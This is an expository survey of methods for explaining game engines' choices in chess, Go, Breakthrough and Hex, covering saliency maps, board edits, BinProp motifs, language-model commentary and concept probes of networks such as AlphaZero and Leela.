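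Go players can run a similar check in seconds. If a map suggests that KataGo played a move to cut two groups apart, the map of the rotated board should highlight the same stones, and editing the board to connect the groups elsewhere should lower KataGo's rating of the move. If either prediction fails, the explanation is probably wrong.

#### Playing on without the piece

Pálsson and Björnsson trained an agent similar to AlphaZero to play Breakthrough, a board game in which the first player to get a piece to the far row wins. They tested maps by letting the agent finish the game. These maps explain the agent's evaluation, not its choice of move, so the test doesn't cover SARFA.

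The agent played on against itself from 10,000 positions, either with all the pieces or after losing the piece that a map ranked highest. In roughly even positions, the player to move won 51 per cent of games with all the pieces. This fell to 31 per cent without the piece ranked highest by removing pieces one at a time, but only to 49 per cent without the piece ranked highest by a simple gradient method, so the pieces that the gradient method ranked highest mattered little.

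Removing one piece at a time did less well in two other tests. It was among the worst methods at identifying pieces a player could lose without losing the advantage, and it gave the lowest importance to the piece that would reach the far row four half-moves later. Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model to the agent's output on many boards with different pieces missing, did best in both tests, probably because they also measure the effect of removing several pieces at once, which SARFA does not.

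### Beyond removing one piece

Like any method that removes one piece at a time, SARFA gives low scores to two pieces that do the same job. It also can't score kings or empty squares, although an open file is often the reason for a rook move. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to test whether an empty square matters.

*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* deals with the king by adapting LIME to shift pieces as well as remove them. On 102 puzzles, this version performed about as well as the best existing methods. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (Fritz and Fürnkranz, 2021) also adapts saliency maps to chess, and *PVCFA* (Molinari, 2023) adds the principal variation, the line of play the engine expects.

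*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Greydanus and colleagues' blurring to a layer inside the network instead of its output. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses randomly placed stones to measure the tension of whole positions, based on 200 games KataGo played against itself. Using one random placement instead of 100 changed the measure by only a few per cent of its peak. A ranking of individual stones could vary much more than this whole-position measure.

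Another approach is to switch off part of the network and leave the board unchanged. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* describes a component of the chess network Maia-3 that affects only knight moves, favouring those that make real threats and suppressing pointless ones. This method can identify part of the calculation behind the network's preference for knight moves, whereas a saliency map can show that a move depends on a certain knight.

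### From important pieces to what the engine values

A SARFA map shows which pieces affect Stockfish's preference for one move over others, not how much Stockfish values each piece. In the opening example, White's queen scores near zero, although losing it would be a disaster for White. The black queen and rook score highly because the bishop attacks them, and the white knight scores highly because it protects the bishop. The map marks all three as important but doesn't show which are targets and which is a defender.

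A pair of edited positions can test a suggested reason why a piece matters. If the knight matters because it guards b6, another white piece that guards b6 should make Bb6 work again. The control edit would put that piece on a similar square from which it does not guard b6. If Stockfish chooses Bb6 again only when the new piece guards b6, the knight very likely matters because it guards that square.

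Maps of many positions can show more general preferences. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a second model to predict a Breakthrough piece's importance from simple facts about it. In all three kinds of map they reported, the row the piece had reached was the best predictor, with at least twice the influence of any other. This fits the rules of Breakthrough, where a player wins by reaching the far row, and the agent had learned this preference by playing against itself. But a piece's row could predict its importance equally well whether the agent was trained to reach the far row or to stop its opponent from reaching it.

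## Comparing two moves by what follows them

To find out why an engine prefers one move to another, a tester can compare positions reached by legal moves instead of editing the board. The tester plays the preferred move on one board and the alternative on the other, continues both games for several moves, and looks for something that is true in the first set of positions and false in the second.

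Strong players already do this by hand. In a 2022 interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler described running many engine games from one position under different conditions and using the results to work out what matters, such as whether one side has to exchange queens. He had also tried a program that puts Stockfish's analysis into words, and found one good insight among about fifty irrelevant ones.

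Every position reached this way is legal and has a real move history, which avoids most of the problems with edited boards. The comparison can also explain moves that removing a piece cannot, such as a quiet king move or one that opens a file five moves later. But although the two boards differ on only a few squares at first, ten half-moves later they may have different pawn structures, pieces and king positions, any of which could account for the gap in evaluation. The positions also depend on how the engine continued each game, so its mistakes affect what the tester sees.

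### Sampling the positions

Press and Golubev designed a test of whether an explanation of a move contains a general idea or only a coincidence. It uses 100 starting positions from master games. In each, Stockfish 18 evaluates the best move between +75 and +125 centipawns for the player to move. It evaluates the alternative between −125 and +50, and at least 75 centipawns below the best move, so the best move keeps a modest advantage that the alternative gives up.

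From each starting position, their program collects three groups of boards:

- Positives follow the best move. Stockfish plays both sides for at least six half-moves, until the position is quiet. The program then branches for up to 12 more half-moves, trying up to six good moves at each turn, and keeps 12 quiet positions in which the advantage survives.
- Negatives come from the same procedure after the weaker move. The program keeps 12 of these.
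- Nearby negatives start out on a positive line. Late in the line, the player with the advantage makes a weaker move than Stockfish's choice, Stockfish makes its best reply, and the advantage is gone. The program keeps eight.

All these boards have the same player to move as the starting position. A deeper search then re-evaluates them, and the worst positive must still be at least 75 centipawns better than the best negative of either kind.

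A nearby negative differs only in the last two half-moves played from a sibling position that keeps the advantage. The two positions are close to an edited pair, except that legal moves create the small difference between them.

### Why the score is the lowest of three accuracies

A language model sees four positives and four negatives, but no nearby negatives, and proposes a motif. This is an idea about the position written as a short Python program that returns true or false for any board. Press and Golubev then run the program on 24 boards the model has not seen, eight from each group. It should return true on the positives and false on the rest. The motif's score is

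score = min(A₁, A₂, A₃)

where the three terms are its accuracies on the positives, the negatives and the nearby negatives.

In one of their examples, the best move is cxd4 and the alternative is Qxb5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the first move and false after the second, so it separates the positives from the negatives. But Black still has the pawn in the nearby negative, where the advantage is gone, so the pawn can't be the advantage. If the motif is true on all eight nearby negatives, its accuracy is 100 per cent on the positives, 100 per cent on the negatives and 0 per cent on the nearby negatives. The average would be 67 per cent, but the score is the lowest of the three, which is zero. A program that always returned false would have the same average and score.

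The nearby negatives can also lead the test to reject a correct explanation. Suppose the best move wins a pawn, and the player later wastes the advantage by allowing an attack. "White is a pawn ahead" is then true both before and after the mistake, so it scores badly, even though the extra pawn is why the first move was better. A motif that only counts material always gives the same result for a nearby negative and its sibling, because the test allows no captures or promotions in the two half-moves between them. The score therefore favours ideas that track whether an advantage still exists over ideas that explain where it came from.

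### The BinProp discovery loop

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp (short for Binary Properties), doesn't ask a model to invent ideas for one position. It first builds a library of motifs that are useful in chess generally. For this it uses 200,000 positions from games between strong players on Lichess. In half of them the player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half behind by the same amount. The library grows over 100 rounds:

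1. The language model proposes a motif. Its prompt contains the current library, recent feedback and some positions that the library fails to sort.
2. The program measures the motif's separation, which is the share of winning positions where it is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of winning positions and 5.5 per cent of losing ones, a separation of 56 points.
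3. The program rejects any motif with a separation of one point or less.
4. It then checks for overlap. If more than 70 per cent of the winning positions where the new motif is true also satisfy an existing motif, it rejects the new one. The exception is a new motif with a higher separation than every motif it overlaps, which replaces them.
5. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and some examples, such as losing positions where the motif was true.

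One candidate motif was an advantage in pieces that outweighed a shortage of pawns. It occurred in 10,870 winning positions, and in all of them the player was also ahead in material. The program rejected it because its separation was 9.7 points, compared with 56.1 for the material motif.

To explain a particular move, BinProp samples positives and negatives as before and ranks the motifs in its library by

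rank = separation × fit

A motif's fit is the share of shown positives where it is true or the share of shown negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. A motif with a separation of 0.10 that is right on all four positives and three of the four negatives has a fit of 0.75, so its rank is 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. BinProp picks the three motifs with the highest rank, and a language model describes them in words. A script checks what it can of the description against the board, such as where the pieces stand.

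The fit check matters much more than the formula. With the language model GLM-5.2, choosing at random among motifs with a fit of at least 50 per cent scored 0.240, slightly better than the full ranking's 0.233. Ranking by separation without checking fit scored 0.012. The value of the feedback is less clear. In short runs, three of four models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing the library or any feedback, though each result came from a single run. Much of BinProp's advantage probably comes from having a stock of general ideas and discarding those that don't fit the position.

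### Results in chess

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the model is given the eight example boards and proposes up to three motifs itself. The table gives the average score over the 100 test positions.

| Language model | Direct prompting | BinProp | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.072 (0.040 to 0.103) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.144 (0.105 to 0.184) |
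| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.042 (−0.004 to 0.088) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.136 (0.089 to 0.186) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.182 (0.147 to 0.218) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.169 (0.132 to 0.206) |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.242 (0.210 to 0.275) |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.265 (0.220 to 0.311) |

BinProp raised the average for every model, although DeepSeek's interval includes zero. When asked directly, the models mostly described the boards they were shown. For example, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5, which was also true of every nearby negative. One of Opus 5's direct proposals was among the exceptions. It required an advanced white pawn and no black knight or bishop in White's half of the board, and it scored 0.875.

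The scores are low even with BinProp. On average, a motif chosen with Fable 5's library is right on only about 30 per cent of the boards in its worst group. A program that flipped a coin for every board would average about 0.35, because it would get roughly half of each group right. A coin isn't a better explanation, but its random answers avoid the zero that a fixed, irrelevant property, like the pawn on d6, tends to score by having the same value on all the related boards. Still, a single BinProp explanation is unreliable. Using the answers to choose the best of the eight models' motifs for each position raises the score to 0.660. Some of that is luck, since the best of 24 coin-flipping programs would reach about 0.60.

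The motifs that score well can also be hard to learn from. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs. One of these applies when the player is not behind in material, has no piece hanging, and has at least one of several advantages, such as a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, a safe passed pawn or an attack on the enemy king. A player who reads that such a motif applies still has to work out which advantage is present. In the two highest-scoring libraries, 76 per cent of motifs used at least two chess concepts, compared with 32 per cent in the two lowest-scoring.

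#### Titled players' preferences

Fifteen players with master titles below grandmaster compared explanations from the two methods. For each question, they saw two positions and chose the text that better explained why one was better than the other. They didn't know which method had produced which text.

| Questions | Answers | Preferred BinProp (95% interval) | Preferred the higher score (95% interval) |
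|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5 to 70.9) | 60.8% (49.8 to 71.5) |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% (49.6 to 82.8) | 68.4% (51.4 to 84.0) |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% (48.4 to 94.7) | 77.5% (52.9 to 95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50 per cent, so the study doesn't establish that players prefer it. The rise from the first row to the last is only weak evidence of a preference, because leaving out the questions that divided the players usually enlarges any majority. Two players who answered the same question agreed only 63 per cent of the time, which suggests that many pairs of explanations were similar in quality.

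#### Agreement with Stockfish

Press and Golubev also asked whether motifs with higher scores contain more chess knowledge. They drew many sets of ten motifs from the four best libraries and fitted a weight to each motif so that the set predicted Stockfish's evaluations of the 200,000 positions. Then they used each set to choose between two continuations, one beginning with Stockfish's best move and the other with a weaker one. Sets with higher average scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

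This is good evidence that the score is higher for ideas that help to judge a position, but not that Stockfish judges positions by those ideas. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea separates favourable positions from unfavourable ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. For example, two bishops against a bishop and a knight may be more common in winning positions partly because players who have kept both bishops also tend to have more space. An engine that responded only to the space would produce the same separation. Replacing one of the bishops with a knight, with a suitable control edit, would help to show whether the engine responds to the pair of bishops or only to the space.

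### Go, draughts and shogi

The same loop works in other games if a suitable engine evaluates the positions. In Go, KataGo sorted positions by score lead, and winning positions were those with a lead of 7.5 to 15 points. BinProp improved all eight models, whose scores ranged from 0.051 to 0.245 with direct prompting and from 0.149 to 0.314 with BinProp. The directly prompted models again relied on coordinates, such as three black stones on a particular stretch of the board. BinProp's motifs estimated territory from the density of nearby stones, or compared how many stones each side had in groups with only one or two liberties.

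Press and Golubev also applied these Go motifs to AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. They compared it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, followed each move for eight half-moves, and found three motifs that were true only after AlphaGo's move. These differences could be coincidental, and because they followed only one continuation per move, they had no nearby negatives to check this.

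In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, all eight models improved, but three improved by less than 0.03. Those three gains may be noise, since the chess test also had 100 positions and its gains were uncertain by at least that much. Draughts gave the highest scores, up to 0.528, but also the only clear failure, with Fable 5, the best model in chess and Go, falling from 0.355 to 0.241. The draughts library was built on only 16,000 positions, and direct prompting already did much better there than in chess, so BinProp had less to add.

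### Language models as explainers of engine moves

BinProp does not use the language model to judge positions. Most other systems let it write the explanation freely, which produces fluent text with many errors. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split commentary on 325 chess moves into small claims and checked them with chess software. Without an engine, six models got 10.0 to 55.5 per cent of the checkable claims wrong and were poor at recognising bad moves. Error rates fell to between 6.7 and 14.6 per cent for the four models that were also tested with an engine and other chess tools. No model, with or without these tools, covered more than 58.3 per cent of the ideas that human experts considered important. The exact rates are uncertain because the checking relies on a language model that makes some mistakes.

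A small edit to the board can show whether an explanation depends on the position at all. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) made 1,000 pairs of Go positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position, one move is atari, meaning it leaves an enemy group with a single liberty. In the second, the group has an extra liberty, so the same move is not atari. A language model trained on Go commentary called the move atari in both positions in 58.1 per cent of pairs, and was right about both in only 14.6 per cent.

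In the second position, where the move is a serious mistake, the model was more likely to prefer it when it had wrongly called it atari. The model's win rates for this move and the better one clearly differed in only about a tenth of cases. In those cases, the model preferred the mistake 90.8 per cent of the time if it had called it atari, and 50 per cent of the time if it had not. Chen and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, so the label may not have caused the preference.

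Giving a language model the engine's continuations helps more than giving it chess vocabulary. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had Stockfish build a small tree of moves for a chess puzzle, with its best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies for the opponent. A language model turned the tree into a written plan, and a player then tried to solve the puzzle by following it. The score was the win probability of the final position. o3 scored 0.62 without help and did no better with a list of relevant concepts such as "fork" (0.61). It scored 0.81 with a plan it had written from the tree and 0.85 with the tree itself, so the plan kept most of the tree's benefit.

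Thirty students also did better with plans. On puzzles from a chess manual, they averaged 0.44 with no plan, 0.51 with o3's plans and 0.53 with the manual's solutions. When the opponent always made the engine's top-ranked reply, o3's plans did slightly better than the manual's solutions, 0.60 against 0.57. o3's plans may cover the main line better than the side lines, but these differences are small compared with the variation between students.

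Press and Golubev tried a version of this method on their own test, where it scored only 0.024 with Fable 5. The two results are compatible because a plan is a guide to what the player should do next, and none of it has to remain true of the board 20 half-moves later.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a model called QUEEN on comparisons between moves. They connected a small language model to Leela's network to let it use the network's internal activity. For each position, the model names three promising moves and explains the position each leads to. A second language model combines these into one explanation of why the best move is better than the others, and QUEEN trains on the result. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

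QUEEN's use of chess ideas improved much less than its play. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, a far weaker player, scored both QUEEN and itself on how correctly they described concepts. It gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61, but it may have favoured its own style. Bhaskar and colleagues think false descriptions can survive each round, because combining three explanations doesn't remove an error in one of them. QUEEN's text also doesn't explain Leela's choices. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN picked a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time.

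### Contrasting lines inside the network

All the methods so far compare boards or descriptions of boards. The same contrast can be applied to what the network computes along each line, which comes closer to asking what the engine itself represents. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, compared the line AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it considered inferior. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that satisfies

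v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every depth *t*, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activity on the preferred and inferior lines. Among the directions that meet this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, so that it would involve few parts of the network.

Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a search might prefer a line. The line may bring something about, such as more active pieces. It may avoid something, such as losing a piece, which reverses the inequality. Or the choice may be arbitrary because the lines are equally good. They exclude arbitrary choices by requiring a clear difference in evaluation or visits. A tester comparing continuations on the board needs the same precaution, since there may be no reason to find for a choice between two equal moves.

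Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extends this to many features at once, using Leela's network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Poupart's version receives the activity for a starting position together with the activity for a later position, either on a good line or on a worse one. It divides its features into common ones, *c*, and differentiating ones, *d*, and its training penalises

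Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ · d⁻|

The first sum is zero when the common features are equally active on both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active on both lines. In principle, *c* ends up with what the two lines share and *d* with what differs between them.

Some of the resulting features look meaningful. One seems to respond to squares where a king would be safe, and another to squares from which a rook could give check or capture something. But Poupart chose these examples by hand, and other features respond mainly to the corner square a1 or to one line of play.

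More importantly, the differentiating features should help tell good lines from bad. A simple classifier using only those features had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.566, compared with 0.537 using only the common features and 0.578 using both. Random guessing would give 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. Poupart's text states that the common features did better, but the paper's table shows the opposite. The gap is small either way, so the training did not separate the two kinds of feature as intended. A differentiating feature may reflect a real difference between two lines that has little to do with why one is better.

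## Comparing edits with concept probing

An edited pair measures only an engine's output. A concept probe is a small model that reads the network's internal activations, the thousands of numbers each layer produces as the network processes a position. From one layer's activations, the probe predicts whether the position has a property people have a name for, such as an open file or a threat of mate. If the predictions are accurate on new positions, that layer holds the property in a form that a small model can read.

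Edits can show that a bishop matters to Leela's evaluation, but not whether the network represents anything like the concept of a bishop pair.

### Training and scoring a probe

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* applied probes to AlphaZero's chess network at many points in its training. A concept there is any rule that gives a position a number. For the bishop pair, the number is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 if not. For mobility or king safety, it is a score from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, including pins, forks and contested files. They trained each probe in four steps:

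1. Collect positions and calculate the concept's value, c, for each one. The study used 100,000 positions from human games for most concepts, and 30,000 more for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions had the property.
2. Run the network on each position and record the activations, z, at one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.
3. Find the weights w and constant b that make ĉ = w · z + b as close as possible to c, while penalising large weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations.
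4. Score the probe on the test positions with r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)², where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing again scores 0.

The probe is deliberately simple. The board already contains everything needed to work out whether there is a threat of mate, and no layer can add information about the position, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the concept by itself from any layer. A simple probe succeeds only if the network has already done most of the calculation.

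Researchers use controls to check whether a probe's accuracy depends on what the network has computed. McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, to see how much the network's processing adds, and also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of the concept, to see whether a probe could fit anything. Other studies probe a copy of the network with random weights.

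### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score during the first 16,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards predicted it with an r² above 0.75, and their accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Probes started to predict many other concepts at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

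The layers where probes could best read a concept also varied. Probes got better at detecting whether a player could capture the enemy queen over the first several layers, partly because each layer passes information only between nearby squares and a bishop's diagonal can cross the whole board. They got better at detecting whether the opponent threatened mate through all the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (how well each side's pieces combine) were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read later.

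A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to detect anywhere in the network. This may be a limitation of the probe, because the penalty on its weights makes properties spread over many squares harder to detect. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a queen in danger by activity on whichever square the queen occupies. A probe with few weights would detect the danger only on the squares where it occurs most often.

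The probes' mistakes could be informative too. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation could ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out first, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them.

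Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, and 100 between versions from 32,000 and 64,000. He thought the 16,000-step version misjudged material, the 32,000-step version had largely mastered it, and the 64,000-step version improved mainly in king safety. His assessment broadly matches the order in which material and king safety began to affect AlphaZero's evaluations.

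### Representing, using and valuing a concept

Kramnik described how AlphaZero played, which a probe cannot do. Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse, and each needs separate evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents the concept | A probe clearly beats its controls | Whether the output depends on it |
| The network uses the concept | Changing the activations that carry it changes the output | Whether those activations carry anything else |
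| The network counts the concept as good | Adding the feature to the board raises the evaluation by more than a control edit does | How the network arrives at the evaluation |

Even if a probe can read the bishop pair perfectly from Leela's network, the network might not use it in its evaluation. Replacing one bishop with a knight, as suggested earlier, would show whether the second bishop affects the evaluation. But even if it does, the network might be adding up open diagonals, with no separate signal for the pair. To find out whether the network uses such a signal, a researcher has to change the signal inside the network.

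A concept that probes can detect may have little effect on an engine's evaluation. Probes could predict Stockfish's imbalance score from AlphaZero's early layers, but the score had almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's evaluations to six of Stockfish's scores. A fitted weight is weaker evidence than an edit, however, because the fit can divide weight among related features.

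Sometimes no board edit can change one concept alone. For example, if a queen is pinned against its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations instead avoids that problem, but may put the network in a state that no real board would produce.

Edits can also test the probe. Replacing one bishop with a knight should switch a bishop-pair probe from yes to no. A separate edit that opens the centre but leaves both bishops in place should not change the probe's output. If it does, the probe has learned something that merely tends to accompany the bishop pair.

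### Accuracy is a rough guide to importance

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson trained new versions of Stockfish 15.1's network to measure how much a concept matters to an engine. For each version, they left out every training position with a certain feature, such as only one player having a queen. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

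| Feature missing from training | Rating points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last feature was a control that they expected to be irrelevant, and its loss is within the margin of error.

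They then probed the normal network for all six features with three kinds of probe. Probe accuracy correlated with rating loss at between 0.68 and 0.73. The probes were about equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered the rating by twice as many points. The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 when they instead used the drop in accuracy from the normal network to the one trained without the feature. Subtracting the accuracy for an untrained network, a common control, did not improve the correlation.

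With only six features, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and for 0.92 from about 0.4 to 0.99. The direct comparison of bishops and knights is stronger evidence. Leaving out positions may also have kept the network from learning other things from them.

The retrained networks valued the pieces differently. The one that never saw a player with the only queen valued the queen about half a pawn lower. Pálsson and Björnsson found this by fitting piece values, but someone could also find it by removing queens from the same positions and comparing the two networks' evaluations.

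A low score from a simple probe can also be misleading. In another experiment, a small network learned to compress a chess board into 32 numbers and rebuild it almost perfectly, so those numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. But the accuracy of a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, fell as training continued. A probe with two hidden layers measured this information more accurately.

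### Hex: probes paired with tests of play

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) checked both what a network represents and how the agent uses that information. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, a game in which two players fill cells on a grid of hexagons and the first to connect their own two sides of the board with a chain wins.

The concepts were nine small patterns that players learn early. In a bridge, for example, two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and the stones connect. For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without it. The boards without it had the same number of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting stones. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board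 in the same way, which destroys the patterns but keeps the information. They then trained a probe on the rearranged boards and subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the original boards.

They tested the agent's play on 100 further boards per pattern. The opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent wins only if it replies correctly. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help connect stones. It did less well with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It still filled them in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes also detected them less accurately. A wasted move does no harm if the game is already won, so training an agent only to win does little to discourage it.

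The agent's play improved before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues think the search found the right replies first, and the network learned the patterns later by training on the moves the search chose. A probe of the network can therefore miss a concept that the agent already uses through search.

Patterns that could win at once were easiest to read in the last layers, and patterns with a longer-term use in the middle layers. Pálsson and Björnsson report that Tomlin and colleagues found concepts from Go commentary were also easier to read in a Go network's later layers, while simple patterns of stones were easier to read in earlier layers.

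The Hex study does not show that the agent wins because of the representations the probes found. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplayed the boards that its network represented badly. They also point out that all the tests of connecting patterns involve stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so the agent might pass them with just a general habit of blocking.

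### Chess960: familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether a network's concepts depend on familiar set-ups. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but is much weaker at Chess960.

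The table shows the accuracy of their best kind of probe after training on ordinary positions.

| Concept | Tested on ordinary chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

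The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent. Its table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, averaging about 7.6. If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance. But accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, which makes some real drop likely.

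Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. The results don't establish this, because the probe was also trained on ordinary positions, and it may be the probe rather than the network that failed to transfer to Chess960. Probes trained and tested on Chess960 alone did no better overall, but they had only 40 training examples per concept. The study reports no control with random labels or an untrained network.

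Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues take this to mean that the network's later processing is alien to human thinking. It could equally mean that the later layers store the same information in a form that simple probes can't detect.

Edits could help to settle whether outposts affect an engine's evaluation in both Chess960 and ordinary positions. In each kind of position, a tester could move a knight from an outpost to an equally safe square that is not one. If the evaluation falls by a similar amount in both, outposts affect it in both, regardless of the probe's result.

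### Finding concepts that people lack

The method Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero doesn't require researchers to name concepts in advance. It looks for directions in the network's activity that separate the lines the search prefers from those it rejects. This addresses a common complaint about probes, that they find only what the researcher thought to name. Most of the directions the method finds are not useful, so much of the work is filtering them.

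They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, so that any concept they found would be one AlphaZero had learned late. They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of the network that seldom chose AlphaZero's moves in these positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new examples. They kept a concept only if this training improved the network's choices more than training on random positions did, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

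Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if activity patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. The test is indirect, because a concept that people would understand might still be rare in human games if they seldom reach the type of position where it applies.

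#### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, which nobody described to them in words. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

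The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 out of 52 after it. If the answers are treated as independent, the gain of 21 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 39. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no group solved both sets without teaching to test for this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes but played another.

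In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, AlphaZero attacks with its bishop on g5, provoking Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3 at once. Schut and colleagues compare the resulting positions in an important line where White later gives up the queen. White is better with the pawn on h6 and lost without it. These positions are in effect an edited pair reached by legal moves, and they show what going to g5 first achieved more clearly than the direction in the network's activity does.

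#### Do edits have the same weakness?

Edits depend less on human concepts than probes do. A program can remove or shift every piece in turn without any theory of chess, and a tester can see how the evaluation changes. A tester who wouldn't have thought to train a probe for "pawn provoked to h6" could still discover that the pawn on h6 matters.

But a tester still has to choose which kinds of edit to try, and the number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of pieces removed at once. With 30 pieces on the board, there are 435 pairs to remove and 4,060 groups of three. A broad idea such as having more space is as hard to isolate with an edit as king safety. Someone also has to think of an explanation for why the pawn matters before further edits can test it.

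### Following an edit through the network

Board edits and concept probing work well together, because an edited board can show where in the network a difference matters. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* did this with Leela's network, without search, on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a much weaker one does not. It used the edits described earlier, which spoil the solution in a way the weaker network misses.

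In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives mate on h4. A small change on h6 makes this sequence fail. An ordinary edited pair would show that h6 matters to the choice of move, but not how.

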